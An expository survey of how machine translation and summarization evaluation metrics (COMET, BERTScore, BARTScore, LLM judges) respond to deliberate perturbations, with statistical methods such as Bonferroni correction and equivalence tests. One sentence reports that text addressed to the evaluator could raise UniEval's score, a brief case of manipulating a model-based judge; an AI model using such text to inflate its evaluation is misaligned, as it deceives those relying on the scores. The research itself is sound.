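If none of the edits affected any metric, about 24 of the 490 tests in DEMETR's appendix would still be significant at the 0.05 level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent or less. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/490, the next with 0.05/489 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Researchers who can tolerate some false positives often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

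With paired tests, correction would change few of DEMETR's conclusions, because a z of 11 or 22 remains significant under any of these methods, but it matters for borderline results. COMET-QE scored the human reference above the machine translation in only 44.4 percent of pairs. Welch's test gives a p of 0.152 for this result, while a sign test gives about 0.0004 if there were no ties. The sign test's p is too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction over all 490 tests, but low enough after one over the 14 tests of this control, where the limit is 0.0036. Researchers should therefore decide which tests belong together before seeing the results.

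*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) handles multiple tests by combining their p-values. It studies LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade texts. A judge grades original summaries, stories, answers and translations, along with several kinds of damaged copies, on criteria such as fluency and coherence. It sees each copy without the original. For each kind of damage and each criterion, a one-sided Wilcoxon test checks whether the originals scored higher.

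Wang and colleagues want to avoid comparing judges by their correlation with human scores, because judges use the rating scale differently. When they replaced names in news summaries with fictional ones, all five judges gave lower scores, but Llama3, Mistral and Qwen went from high scores to moderate ones, while GPT4-Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate scores to much lower ones. A judge may therefore agree more closely with a particular group of annotators just because its scores are generally about as high as theirs. Comparing each judge only with itself removes this effect.

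To combine the p-values p₁, p₂ and so on from the different criteria, Wang and colleagues use a weighted harmonic mean, which tolerates tests that depend on each other. They then turn the result into a "discernment score":

p = 1 / Σⱼ (wⱼ / pⱼ)

D = log p / log 0.05

D is 1 when p is 0.05, and higher values mean stronger evidence that the damage lowered the judge's scores. Ten experts set the weights wⱼ, which add up to 1, by choosing the criterion that each kind of damage should affect most. If four experts choose coherence, one chooses consistency and five choose fluency, the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The weights are meant to give a judge less credit for lowering the wrong score. Each judge also gets an average D over all kinds of damage and a minimum D, which is its result on the kind it detects least well.

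The weights may not achieve their purpose. Suppose the p-values for coherence, consistency and fluency are 0.2, 0.001 and 0.3. The judge then clearly lowered only its consistency scores, and just one expert in ten had chosen consistency. The combined p is still 0.0096 and D is 1.5, well above the threshold. A weight of 0.1 can offset a p-value by only a factor of ten, and p-values often differ by much more.

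Like p-values, D also depends on sample size. For a clear effect, doubling the number of texts roughly doubles D. It can rank judges that graded the same texts, but it doesn't measure how often a judge detects an error. Judges often give whole-number grades, so many pairs will be tied, and the standard Wilcoxon test leaves ties out. If a judge gave the damaged text the same grade as the original in 900 of 1,000 pairs, a grade one point lower in 80 and one point higher in 20, z would be 6 and D about 7. That is an excellent score, even though the judge penalized only 8 percent of the damaged texts.

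### Showing that a score did not change

When an edit preserves meaning, the test needs to show that the score held steady, and a nonsignificant result can't show this. ROUGE-2 has a p-value of 1.000 for lowercased sentences because its score did hold steady. The edit never lowered it and the average didn't change, presumably because the program converts all text to lowercase first. METEOR's result for repeated words is also nonsignificant, with a p-value of 0.662, but its score fell in most pairs.

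An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest average change that is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true change is at least that large, in one direction or the other. The common procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), computes

t₁ = (D̄ + δ) / SE and t₂ = (D̄ − δ) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the average drop. If t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ significantly below it, the change is smaller than δ in both directions. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the average drop lies entirely between −δ and δ.

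In the earlier example, the average drop is 0.002 and the paired 90 percent interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0024. The drop is highly significant, but the whole interval lies within a margin of 0.005, so the two versions are equivalent by that standard. The unpaired interval runs from −0.0017 to 0.0057. It includes both zero and the margin, so a researcher who ignored the pairing could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

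*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of test. The researchers had GPT-4o review 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and then review versions with exaggerated claims, missing technical details or typing errors. They used the Wilcoxon test to look for changes in the scores and TOST to check whether they had stayed the same to within a set margin. The margin was 0.5 for individual criteria, scored from 1 to 4, and 1.0 for the overall rating, scored from 1 to 10.

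Removing technical details should have lowered the soundness score, but the scores before and after were equivalent. An equivalence test suits this case because it supports the claim that the model did not react to the change, whereas a nonsignificant Wilcoxon result could also have come from too few papers.

The same edit produced a statistically significant drop in the presentation score. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mistakes missing methods for poor presentation, which they call a fundamental misunderstanding, but the average drop rounds to 0.00 on the four-point scale. They ran the equivalence test only where the Wilcoxon test had found no difference, so a change that was significant but negligible counted as a failure. Running both tests every time would have been better. The equivalence margins are also generous, since a half-point change in a test set's average would be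 large on a four-point scale and most of the average changes were below 0.05.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part of an equivalence test. For learned metrics, one option is the WMT25 threshold described earlier, which is 0.014 for BERTScore averages. Another is to compare edits and require, for example, that lowercasing reduce the score less than half as much as a wrong number does. The second option fits the question of meaning and form better, and it doesn't depend on the metric's scale.

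### Comparing the drop with human judgment

None of these tests can show whether a drop has the right size. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Ananya Sai and colleagues use human ratings as the standard. For an original text p and an edited copy p′, they compute

s = [h(p′) − h(p)] − [f(p′) − f(p)]

where h is the human score and f the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen annotators with training in language processing gave each type of edit a penalty from 0 to 10, and h(p′) is 1 minus the average penalty divided by 10. Since the original has no penalty, s is simply the metric's drop minus the human one. If people give negation a penalty of 8 and a metric falls by 0.05, s is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, and the metric reacts too little. If a synonym has a penalty of 0.5 and the metric falls by 0.30, s is 0.25, and it reacts too much. (These numbers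 are invented.)

The study tests 34 types of edit across six tasks, including translation, summarization and image captioning. Some edits, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours", should leave the score unchanged. Agreement among the annotators was high. When they were randomly split into two halves, the average penalties from each half had a Kendall correlation of 0.79.

BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, another metric that compares contextual word vectors, were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings across the tasks. But when a translation contained a negation, an antonym, a changed name or a changed number, their scores fell much less than people thought they should. Their high correlation with human ratings therefore didn't mean they would adequately penalize the errors that matter most for meaning. In dialogue, no metric penalized evasive replies such as "I'm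 sorry, can you repeat?" as annotators did. ViLBERTScore, then a leading metric for image captions, was insensitive to changes in people's gender and objects' attributes.

Jumbling the words changed BLEURT and MoverScore scores about as much as it changed human ratings, which was not true of BERTScore. But BERTScore was less affected than BLEURT when numerals were changed to words, and its scores stayed steady when the candidate was a different but correct reference.

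This last result seems to conflict with the evidence that differences in wording lower BERTScore more than errors do, but the scale may explain it. Raw BERTScores occupy a narrow band. Unless the normalization stretches that band, the score can't fall by 0.8 for a negation, and a rewording will also seem to reduce it very little. A metric that hardly moved would appear to penalize every serious error too little and to treat every harmless change correctly. Subtracting the drop for the correct alternative from the drop for the negation, and comparing the result with the same difference in human penalties, would show whether the metric distinguishes the two.

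The checklists' human ratings are also rather coarse because annotators rated types of edit. Every negation has the same penalty, whatever the sentence, so a paired test can't compare metric and human drops on individual sentences. Karpinska and colleagues add that many of the checklists' edits change more than one thing and that nobody checked them by hand. DEMETR's pairs are cleaner, so a study could collect human ratings for each of them and test whether the metric and human drops differ.

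## Truncation, reordering and repetition in longer texts

Most of the tests described so far change a few words in a single sentence. Longer texts can also stop too early, present events in the wrong order or repeat a phrase over and over. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether metrics detect such errors in translations, summaries and open-ended writing, in which a model continues a text freely.

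### Adding noise in steps

Each translation or summarization test needs at least two human-written texts based on the same input. One becomes the candidate and another the reference, so the candidate starts out good but differs in wording from the reference. He et al. then damage the candidate step by step, for instance by cutting off the last 10 percent and then the last 20 percent, while keeping the source and reference unchanged. A metric passes if its average score falls at every step.

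The researchers compute a noise ratio for each step to compare different kinds of damage. This is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the damaged text, divided by the original's length. Moving a sentence counts as both a deletion and an insertion, so they halve the ratio for tests that change the order.

| Task | Candidates | Typical length | References |
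|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 1,000 from WMT 2021 | one sentence | another human translation |
| Chinese–English translation | 100 from TED talks | seven sentences | another human translation |
| summarization | 100 from CNN/Daily Mail | three sentences | ten other human summaries |
| open-ended writing | 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs | seven or eight sentences | 1,000 other paragraphs, for one metric only |

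This standard is more lenient than DEMETR's accuracy in one way, because a metric can pass even if its score rises for many individual texts. But it also detects metrics whose scores drop after slight damage and then stay flat as the damage increases, which a single-step test would miss.

### Truncated summaries

The metrics passed most of the tests, but many failed the truncation test. On the news summaries, BERTScore's F1 did not fall as more text was cut from the end. He and colleagues plotted precision and recall separately and found that recall fell, as it should, but precision rose and canceled out the drop.

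As an invented example, suppose the tokens in the first half of a summary have an average best match of 0.90 in the reference, and those in the second half 0.80. Precision is then 0.85, and if recall is 0.86, F1 is 0.855. Deleting the second half raises precision to 0.90. If recall drops to 0.82, F1 still rises slightly, to 0.858.

He et al. suspect that different summaries of the same article overlap more in their openings than in their endings. This is plausible for news, where summaries tend to start with the main event and then differ in the details. Using ten references may have made the problem worse, because BERTScore normally keeps only the score against the best-matching reference. A shortened summary therefore only has to resemble the shortest of the ten.

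The rise in precision is reasonable because what remains of the summary is still accurate, but F1 is misleading as a measure of overall quality when half the content is missing. BARTScore has the same problem when it computes the probability of the candidate given either the reference or the source. It averages over the candidate's tokens, so missing content cannot lower the score directly. When it computed the probability of the reference given the candidate, the score fell with truncation, as it should. He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight.

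All the metrics passed the truncation test on the single-sentence German–English translations. He and colleagues point out that the two human translations of these sentences mostly differ by only a few tokens. Precision is therefore already high, so truncation can't raise it much, but it still lowers recall.

That explanation doesn't cover COMET-QE and PRISM-QE, which don't use the reference. Both failed on longer texts but passed on single sentences, probably because a cut turns a one-sentence translation into a fragment but leaves most sentences in a seven-sentence paragraph whole. If so, they passed the single-sentence test by detecting the broken sentence rather than the missing information.

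### Sentences in the wrong order

Switching sentences leaves each one intact but can disrupt the order of events. One of the Wikipedia paragraphs, a biography, opens with the German invasion of Norway. After six switches, the invasion comes up only in the second-to-last sentence.

BARTScore failed this test on the summaries when it scored the reference given the candidate, the direction that had handled truncation well, so no single direction passed both tests. BART can probably copy words from anywhere in its input, so the order of the input sentences matters little. ROUGE-2 passed, but its score barely fell, presumably because it counts two-word sequences and switching sentences changes only those at sentence boundaries.

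The other metric that failed was MAUVE, which evaluates open-ended writing. It compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones, using the vector of each text's final token. By default the vectors come from GPT-2, an older language model that relies mostly on nearby words. When He et al. replaced ten tokens in each text with random ones, MAUVE's score fell from 0.961 to 0.949 if the random tokens were at the start, 0.898 if they were in the middle, and 0.005 if they were at the end. With RoBERTa's vectors, it fell to 0.1 or below in all three cases.

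For the switching test, the researchers therefore left the last sentence in place. MAUVE failed with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa but passed with ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words. The ELECTRA version also agreed best with human judgments of how sensible the texts were, but that comparison involved only about eight text generators.

### Repetition and common phrases

Language models assign high probabilities to repetitive text. To test whether metrics inherit this weakness, He and colleagues added 10, 20 or 30 copies of a text's last four tokens to its end. The BARTScore results below come from a version of BART fine-tuned on news summaries. Higher scores are better.

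| Metric | Texts | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, reference → candidate | summaries | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore, source → candidate | summaries | −1.38 | −1.49 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| BARTScore, candidate → reference | summaries | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| BARTScore, average of both reference directions | translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
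| BLEURT | translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the next copy is easy to predict, so its tokens raise the average log-probability. If a 60-token summary averages −2.7 and the 40 tokens in ten added copies average −1.2, the new average is (60 × −2.7 + 40 × −1.2)/100 = −2.1. In DEMETR, repeating just the last word usually lowered BARTScore, so a short repetition can lower the score even though a long one raises it. When the candidate is the input, repetition barely changes the score, because BART's predictions need not depend on the repeated text.

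BLEURT scored all the repetitive translations below the originals, but its score rose as the repetition got worse. A test with only one level of repetition would not have revealed the increase.

He and colleagues also built meaningless texts by randomly stringing together the most frequent four-token sequences in Wikipedia text, to a length of 256 tokens. One result includes "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". They scored the texts by GPT-2's perplexity, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Real paragraphs scored −25.6, lower than random strings of the ten most common sequences (−4.5) or the 100 most common (−18.2).

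GPT-2's probabilities were highest near the end of each sequence, where the preceding words make the next one easy to guess. These high probabilities raised the score more than the lack of connection between sequences lowered it. RoBERTa, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, also scored strings of the 10 or 50 most common sequences higher than real text, but not strings of the 100 most common.

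This trick did not work on the translation and summarization metrics, probably because random phrases match neither the source nor the reference. Even a crude comparison with a reference thus protects a metric against fluent nonsense.

### Copied sources and drifting meaning

A system could also submit the source as its translation or summary. When the candidate was the untranslated German, COMET's average score for the German–English sentences fell from 0.531 to −0.079, but COMET-QE's rose from 0.114 to 0.126. COMET-QE compares the candidate with the source, and nothing in its design checks which language the candidate is in.

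Using a copy of the whole article as its summary raised BERTScore's recall from 0.266 to 0.332, but lower precision brought F1 down from 0.223 to 0.065. BARTScore rose from −1.38 to −0.37 in the source-to-candidate direction, since text that already appears in the input is easy to predict. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would prevent this, but would also favor summaries that are too short. UniEval, which scores a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it, rose from 0.864 to 0.920. He et al. concede that a copied article is coherent and consistent with its source, so the individual answers are defensible even though the text isn't a summary. They also found that text addressed to the evaluator could raise UniEval's score.

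COMET-QE's other failure on single sentences says more about meaning. In this test, RoBERTa replaces one token after another with a word that fits the surrounding sentence. Since RoBERTa has no access to the source, the sentence stays fluent while its meaning drifts. These are two of the paper's examples:

| Original translation | After the replacements | Change in COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|
| A security service monitors the curfew. | The security force enforced the laws. | +3.0% |
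| Greens and SPD blamed the State government for shared responsibility. | Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure. | +18.6% |

Nobody checked that every edited sentence had changed its meaning, but scores from most other metrics fell sharply on the same edits. COMET-QE also missed sentences that kept the topic but changed who did what, which are more realistic errors than DEMETR's unrelated sentences.

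### Scorers that favor their own model's text

Many summarization systems are based on BART, the model that BARTScore uses. To test whether this gives them an advantage, He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5, a similar model from Google, on the same news summaries. Each model wrote summaries and scored the summaries from all four models by their probability given the article. The table shows the average scores.

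| Summaries written by | Score from BART-base | Score from BART-large | Score from T5-small | Score from T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model gave its own summaries the highest score by a wide margin, so the choice of evaluator determines which system ranks first. This is almost unavoidable because the models wrote their summaries with beam search, which searches for text that the model assigns a high probability, and the evaluator then measures nearly the same probability.

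He et al. add that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but their numbers support this only for BART. T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly higher than T5-base's, and T5-base scored T5-small's summaries only 0.004 higher than BART-base's.

The same pattern appeared with perplexity. Larger versions of GPT-2 should write better text, and OPT-2.7b, a larger model from a different developer, ranked the output of three GPT-2 sizes from largest to smallest. But the small and medium versions of GPT-2 each ranked their own output first.

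*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 20 evaluators and 500 articles from each of two news collections. The evaluators again tended to favor summaries from their own model, most strongly when the writer and evaluator also matched in size and training data. Training data also mattered across model families. T5 evaluators trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries, preferred summaries from a BART model trained on XSum to those from a T5 model without that training. Some evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries.

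Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its lowest-scoring system got 0 and its highest got 1. This makes the evaluators' preferences easy to compare but hides their absolute size, since even a tiny gap between the best and worst systems would be stretched to the full range from 0 to 1.

In both studies the bias was weaker when the evaluator used a human reference instead of the source. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) explains why reference-free scorers are especially vulnerable. A model that can score any output for a given source can also generate outputs, by searching for the one with the best score. Using the model as a metric therefore amounts to comparing other systems with it, and it may rank better texts, including human ones, below its own. The paper recommends against using such metrics to measure progress on a task.

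### BLEU passed every translation test

He et al. warn against using their results to rank metrics. BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet earlier studies had found that learned metrics agreed better with human ratings. They take a failed test to show only that a metric needs improvement in that respect.

Like DEMETR, these tests include no harmless rewording, so BLEU can pass them just by lowering its score whenever words change or disappear. But the argument from human ratings has weakened since 2022, because at WMT25 BLEU agreed with raters slightly better than COMET-22 did.

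### Errors that span several sentences

*MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) is a test for whole documents that includes both harmful and harmless edits. It uses English documents averaging about 11 sentences from the WMT24++ test sets. A strong system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a weak one, Aya 23, translated them into French, Spanish and German.

Some edits remove, repeat or reorder about a fifth of the document's sentences. Splitting a sentence in two at a comma is the harmless control. Other edits are meant to leave each sentence acceptable but make the document inconsistent. They switch between past tenses, replace a recurring word with a synonym in some places ("crisis" becomes "turmoil"), or swap conjunctions for near-synonyms.

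Dahan and colleagues used eight metrics to score documents in windows of 1, 3, 6 or 9 consecutive sentences. They moved the window forward one sentence at a time and averaged the scores. They ran paired t-tests on the score differences between original and edited documents and computed accuracy.

With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics detected 90 to 100 percent of the removed, repeated and reordered sentences. Such edits are easy to detect at this length because they leave some sentences misaligned with their source or reference. Accuracy fell with longer windows. For removed sentences, the accuracy of GEMBA-MQM, a prompted language model, fell from 93 percent with three-sentence windows to 75 percent with nine-sentence windows.

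Dahan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to dilution, since one bad sentence counts for less among eight good ones, but dilution alone doesn't explain it because longer windows also overlap more. For example, an 11-sentence document might have one error in the middle that lowers its sentence's score by 0.9. With one-sentence windows, the document's average falls by 0.9/11, or 0.08. With nine-sentence windows, all three windows contain the error. If each window's score were the average of its sentences' scores, each would fall by 0.1, and so would the document's average. The metrics must therefore react less than proportionally to an error in a long text. The decline for reordering is simpler to explain, because a misplaced sentence is often still in the same window as its counterpart.

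In one-sentence windows, MetricX-24-QE, a reference-free metric from Google, gave the undamaged translation a better score than the version with a repeated sentence less than 50 percent of the time. Dahan and colleagues suggest that it gives longer text better scores, but they also found that its scores for undamaged translations got worse as the windows grew, which is evidence against that explanation.

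The harmless split lowered BLEU, chrF and BERTScore in 95 to 97 percent of documents, even with one-sentence windows. COMET's score fell more often with longer windows, in 76 percent of documents with one-sentence windows and 89 percent with nine-sentence windows. These percentages count any drop, however small, so they don't show whether a split lowers scores as much as a missing sentence does.

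For the edits that make a document inconsistent, accuracy should be about 50 percent with one-sentence windows and rise with more context. The table shows accuracy in percent with windows of one and nine sentences.

| Edit | BERTScore | COMET | COMETKiwi | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recurring word replaced by a synonym | 79 → 79 | 64 → 56 | 38 → 58 | about 82, then lower |
| past tenses mixed | 66 → 68 | about 50 throughout | 32 → 52 | 67 → 74 |
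| conjunctions replaced | 77 → 76 | about 50 throughout | 34 → 50 | about 50 → 62 |

BERTScore has the highest accuracy in some rows even though it doesn't detect any inconsistency. The original word appeared in the reference for 56 percent of the synonym edits, while the replacement appeared there for less than 5 percent. BERTScore's scores fell because the edits moved the wording away from the reference, regardless of the surrounding sentences. The test also put BERTScore at a disadvantage, because Dahan and colleagues ran it on French, Spanish and German with an encoder trained on English.

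Without context, COMETKiwi usually scored the edited version higher, and adding context raised its accuracy only to roughly chance. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits and may have made some sentences smoother. MetricX-24 gives the best evidence that a metric can use context, gaining 7 points on tenses and 12 on conjunctions. Dahan and colleagues conclude that no current metric really captures such errors, which seems slightly too strong for MetricX-24. Some edits also damaged individual sentences. In a manual check of French examples, only 7 of 13 tense edits to Aya's translations left both versions acceptable, compared with 17 of 18 for Gemini's.

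They recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. They also used GPT-4o-mini for GEMBA-MQM, so their results for that metric may not apply to stronger language models.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, made Korean documents inconsistent without editing any sentence. They combined segments translated by different systems, so that terms, names and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next. When readers compared such a passage with one from a single system, they identified the single-system passage as the work of one translator in 87.3 percent of trials.

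None of 14 automatic metrics gave the mixed documents meaningfully lower scores, and equivalence tests confirmed this for all of them. This result was almost guaranteed for the six metrics that score each segment separately, because they give a segment the same score wherever it appears. The other eight process longer stretches of text, so their results are more informative. Three of them scored the mixed documents slightly higher, by more than a negligible amount on at least some scales, but within the margins that Kim and colleagues had set. Some of these margins were generous. The margin for xCOMET, a later version of COMET, was 0.05, while the best and worst translation systems differed by only about 0.08.

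Professional translators did no better when they scored the documents segment by segment with the whole text in view, giving the consistent documents an average of 86.1 out of 100 and the mixed ones 86.9. Since readers can perceive the inconsistency, Kim and colleagues attribute the scores to the rating procedure, which has no place to record it. Metrics such as COMET are trained on ratings of individual segments, so longer inputs alone are unlikely to make them penalize inconsistent documents.

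## COMET scores for empty and wrong-language translations

Translation systems can produce empty lines or text in the wrong language, errors that readers easily notice. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested how heavily COMET penalizes these errors. They used the reference-based COMET-22 and the reference-free COMETKiwi-22, which both score translations from 0 to 1.

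The real translations came from Online-A, one of the systems at WMT 2023. The researchers replaced them with empty lines, with unrelated human-written sentences from the previous year's test set, and with those same sentences with their words shuffled. The table shows average scores.

| Candidate | COMET-22, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | COMETKiwi-22, English–German | COMETKiwi-22, German–English |
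|---|---|---|---|---|
| real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| empty line | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| unrelated sentence, fluent | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| unrelated sentence, shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

In English–German, COMET-22 scored an unrelated sentence 0.464 lower than the real translation, and shuffling the unrelated sentence's words lowered the score by another 0.129. Since the unrelated sentence already had no correct content, the second drop penalizes form alone. COMET-22 therefore responds to both meaning and form, but more strongly to meaning.

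COMETKiwi-22 also detects unrelated sentences much better than its predecessor COMET-QE did in DEMETR. COMETKiwi-22's average score fell by 0.35 to 0.47 in all four language directions that Zouhar and colleagues tested, probably because it encodes the source and candidate together.

The scores for empty lines are harder to defend. COMETKiwi-22 gave empty German–English translations two thirds of the score of real ones. One could argue that an empty line should score above an unrelated sentence, because no translation is better than a misleading one, but that wouldn't justify a score this high.

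### Why an empty line does not score zero

BLEU gives an empty translation a score of zero because it shares no words with the reference. COMET has no such rule and instead predicts human ratings. Under the rating guidelines, a translation that preserves none of the meaning should get 0, but COMET's training data consist of real system output. Zouhar and colleagues think these data probably contain no empty translations rated 0, so training would never correct the network's score for an empty text.

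Including a few very poor translations in COMET's training data might not bring its scores for similar translations down to zero. Training minimizes squared error, so the best prediction for a group of similar texts is their average rating. If raters gave half of the very poor translations 0.1 and the other half 0.5, predicting 0.3 for all of them would minimize the error.

The training ratings also affect the scores of ordinary translations. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET after removing the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings, and its average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. When they removed the highest quarter instead, the average fell to 0.765. A score of 0.335 therefore has no fixed meaning such as "a third of the content is correct".

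COMET does not give all empty translations the same score. It combines the candidate's vector with those of the source and reference, so its input varies even when every candidate is empty. Earlier work that Zouhar and colleagues cite found that a model can partly predict human ratings from the source alone, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. If COMET has learned this pattern, it may score an empty translation of an easy sentence higher than one of a hard sentence.

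They also showed that COMET can learn cues unrelated to the translation. They put the year of the WMT competition in front of each training translation, then scored one test set with different years attached. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021", the years with the lowest and highest ratings in the training data.

### How often an empty line beats a real translation

Across eight language directions, COMET-22 scored an empty line above Online-A's translation for 21 of 12,861 sentences, or about one in 600. COMETKiwi-22 did so for 25. The rate varied by direction: COMET-22 made no such errors on 558 English-to-German sentences, while COMETKiwi-22 made eight on 550 German-to-English sentences, or 1.45 percent. Some of these translations may have been very bad, but an empty line should at best tie with them.

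COMET's perfect accuracy on this control in DEMETR is compatible with the newer result, because DEMETR used a full stop as the empty translation, an older COMET model, and translations already checked for critical errors. DEMETR also had no very short sentences, which matters because COMET-22 tends to score empty candidates lower when the source is longer.

The number of pairs matters too. In the four directions into English, COMET-22 made 12 errors in 6,078 pairs. At that rate, a test with 1,000 pairs would have about a one in seven chance of finding no errors, even without any of these differences. A metric can also get every pair right and still give empty lines a score of 0.35.

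The score COMET gives empty lines affects how systems compare on their averages. By the WMT25 threshold described earlier, a gap of 0.017 between two COMET-22 averages is large enough to matter. With the English–German averages above, a system could leave 3.4 percent of its lines empty before its average dropped by that much. If empty lines scored zero, the limit would be 2 percent.

### Translations into the wrong language

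COMET's encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages. This lets COMET compare a translation with its source, but also lets a translation in the wrong language get a high score. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with Online-A's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English sources, scoring each against the references for all three languages.

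| Candidate | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| unrelated sentence in the wanted language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

When the task called for Russian, a Ukrainian translation scored only 0.056 lower than a Russian one and far higher than an unrelated Russian sentence. Even a Chinese translation outscored the unrelated Russian sentence. This order is reasonable for a measure of meaning, since the Chinese text expresses what the source says, but wrong for a measure of translation quality, because a reader who needs Russian can't use a Chinese translation. The Ukrainian case is less extreme because Russian speakers can often understand some Ukrainian.

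A system could translate 30 percent of its sentences into Ukrainian instead of Russian before its COMET-22 average fell by 0.017, the WMT25 threshold. This estimate is rough because the threshold comes from other data.

Rewording the reference without changing its meaning can lower COMET scores about as much as translating into the wrong language. In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues scored 22 English–German systems from 2019 against the official reference and against a version that people had paraphrased as much as possible. The paraphrased reference lowered the scores of 21 systems by 0.050 to 0.059, about as much as writing Ukrainian instead of Russian did. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, because all their scores fell by similar amounts.

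Zouhar and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase the translations of ten of these systems. This lowered COMET-22's average scores by 0.005 to 0.026, compared with a drop of 0.025 for Russian output where Ukrainian was wanted. Nobody checked the paraphrases for new errors, so part of the drop may reflect real mistakes. COMET-22 seems to penalize the wrong language about as much as a change of style.

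The wrong-language test excluded COMETKiwi-22 because it does not use a reference translation, which would show which language the user wants. COMET-QE also lacks a reference, which allowed untranslated German to score well.

### Empty strings in newer metrics

WMT mostly tests metrics on the output of strong translation systems, but people also use them on weaker ones. The Metric Score Landscape Challenge covers some of the missing cases. For *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) sent WMT's participants a test set with empty strings, text in the wrong language and very poor translations, and the participants returned their metrics' scores. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) repeated this with newer metrics.

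The empty-string tests simulate a system that writes nothing for a real source or writes something for an empty one. The texts are punctuation marks, words, phrases and longer segments, with at most ten of each per language pair. The 2024 results below are for English–German and the 2025 results are for Japanese–Chinese.

| Metric | Year | Nothing written for a real source | Text written for an empty source |
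|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 2024 | low for full sentences, higher for short texts | low for full sentences, higher for short texts |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 2024 | middling to high | some scores above those of all real translations |
| GEMBA-ESA | 2024 | usually the lowest score, occasionally the highest | usually the lowest score, occasionally middling or the highest |
| mr7.2.1 | 2025 | mostly very low, but high for some full segments | always the lowest score |
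| UvA-MT | 2025 | always very low | low for short texts, up to middling for full segments |
| Polycand-2 | 2025 | no clear pattern | low for short texts, up to middling for full segments |

COMET-22's pattern makes some sense, because leaving out a punctuation mark does less harm than leaving out a sentence. MetricX-24-Hybrid and xCOMET did worse, giving middling to high scores to empty translations. A year later, MetricX-25 still gave empty translations middling scores.

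GEMBA-ESA and mr7.2.1 both prompt a large language model for a score. They usually score an empty text as a failure, but sometimes give it a top score. A single such score raises a system's average as much as a perfect translation would, and it is harder to anticipate than COMET's consistent 0.3 or 0.4.

BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 always gave empty translations a score of zero in the 2024 tests. BERTScore's zero must come from a special rule in the software, since its raw scores normally stay near the top of the range even for bad text. Any developer could add such a rule, and Knowles and colleagues were surprised at how many had not.

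These errors can affect which systems people evaluate. In 2024, WMT's organizers used MetricX-23-XL and a large version of COMETKiwi to choose which translation systems would get human ratings. Knowles and colleagues found this worrying because related metrics had given high scores to translations with missing or invented text.

### Very poor translations

Knowles and colleagues saved copies of their own translation models at different stages of training to get bad translations of known relative quality. The earliest copies produced nonsense, and later ones improved to a mediocre level. The researchers confirmed this quality order with BLEU and by reading samples.

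In 2024, two reference-based metrics, PrismRefSmall and PrismRefMedium, scored the worst English–German model above some better ones. GEMBA-ESA and xCOMET gave nearly the same low score to all the weak models. That is no problem at WMT, but it makes GEMBA-ESA and xCOMET less useful for developing a system for a language with little training data, because the early versions may all be poor.

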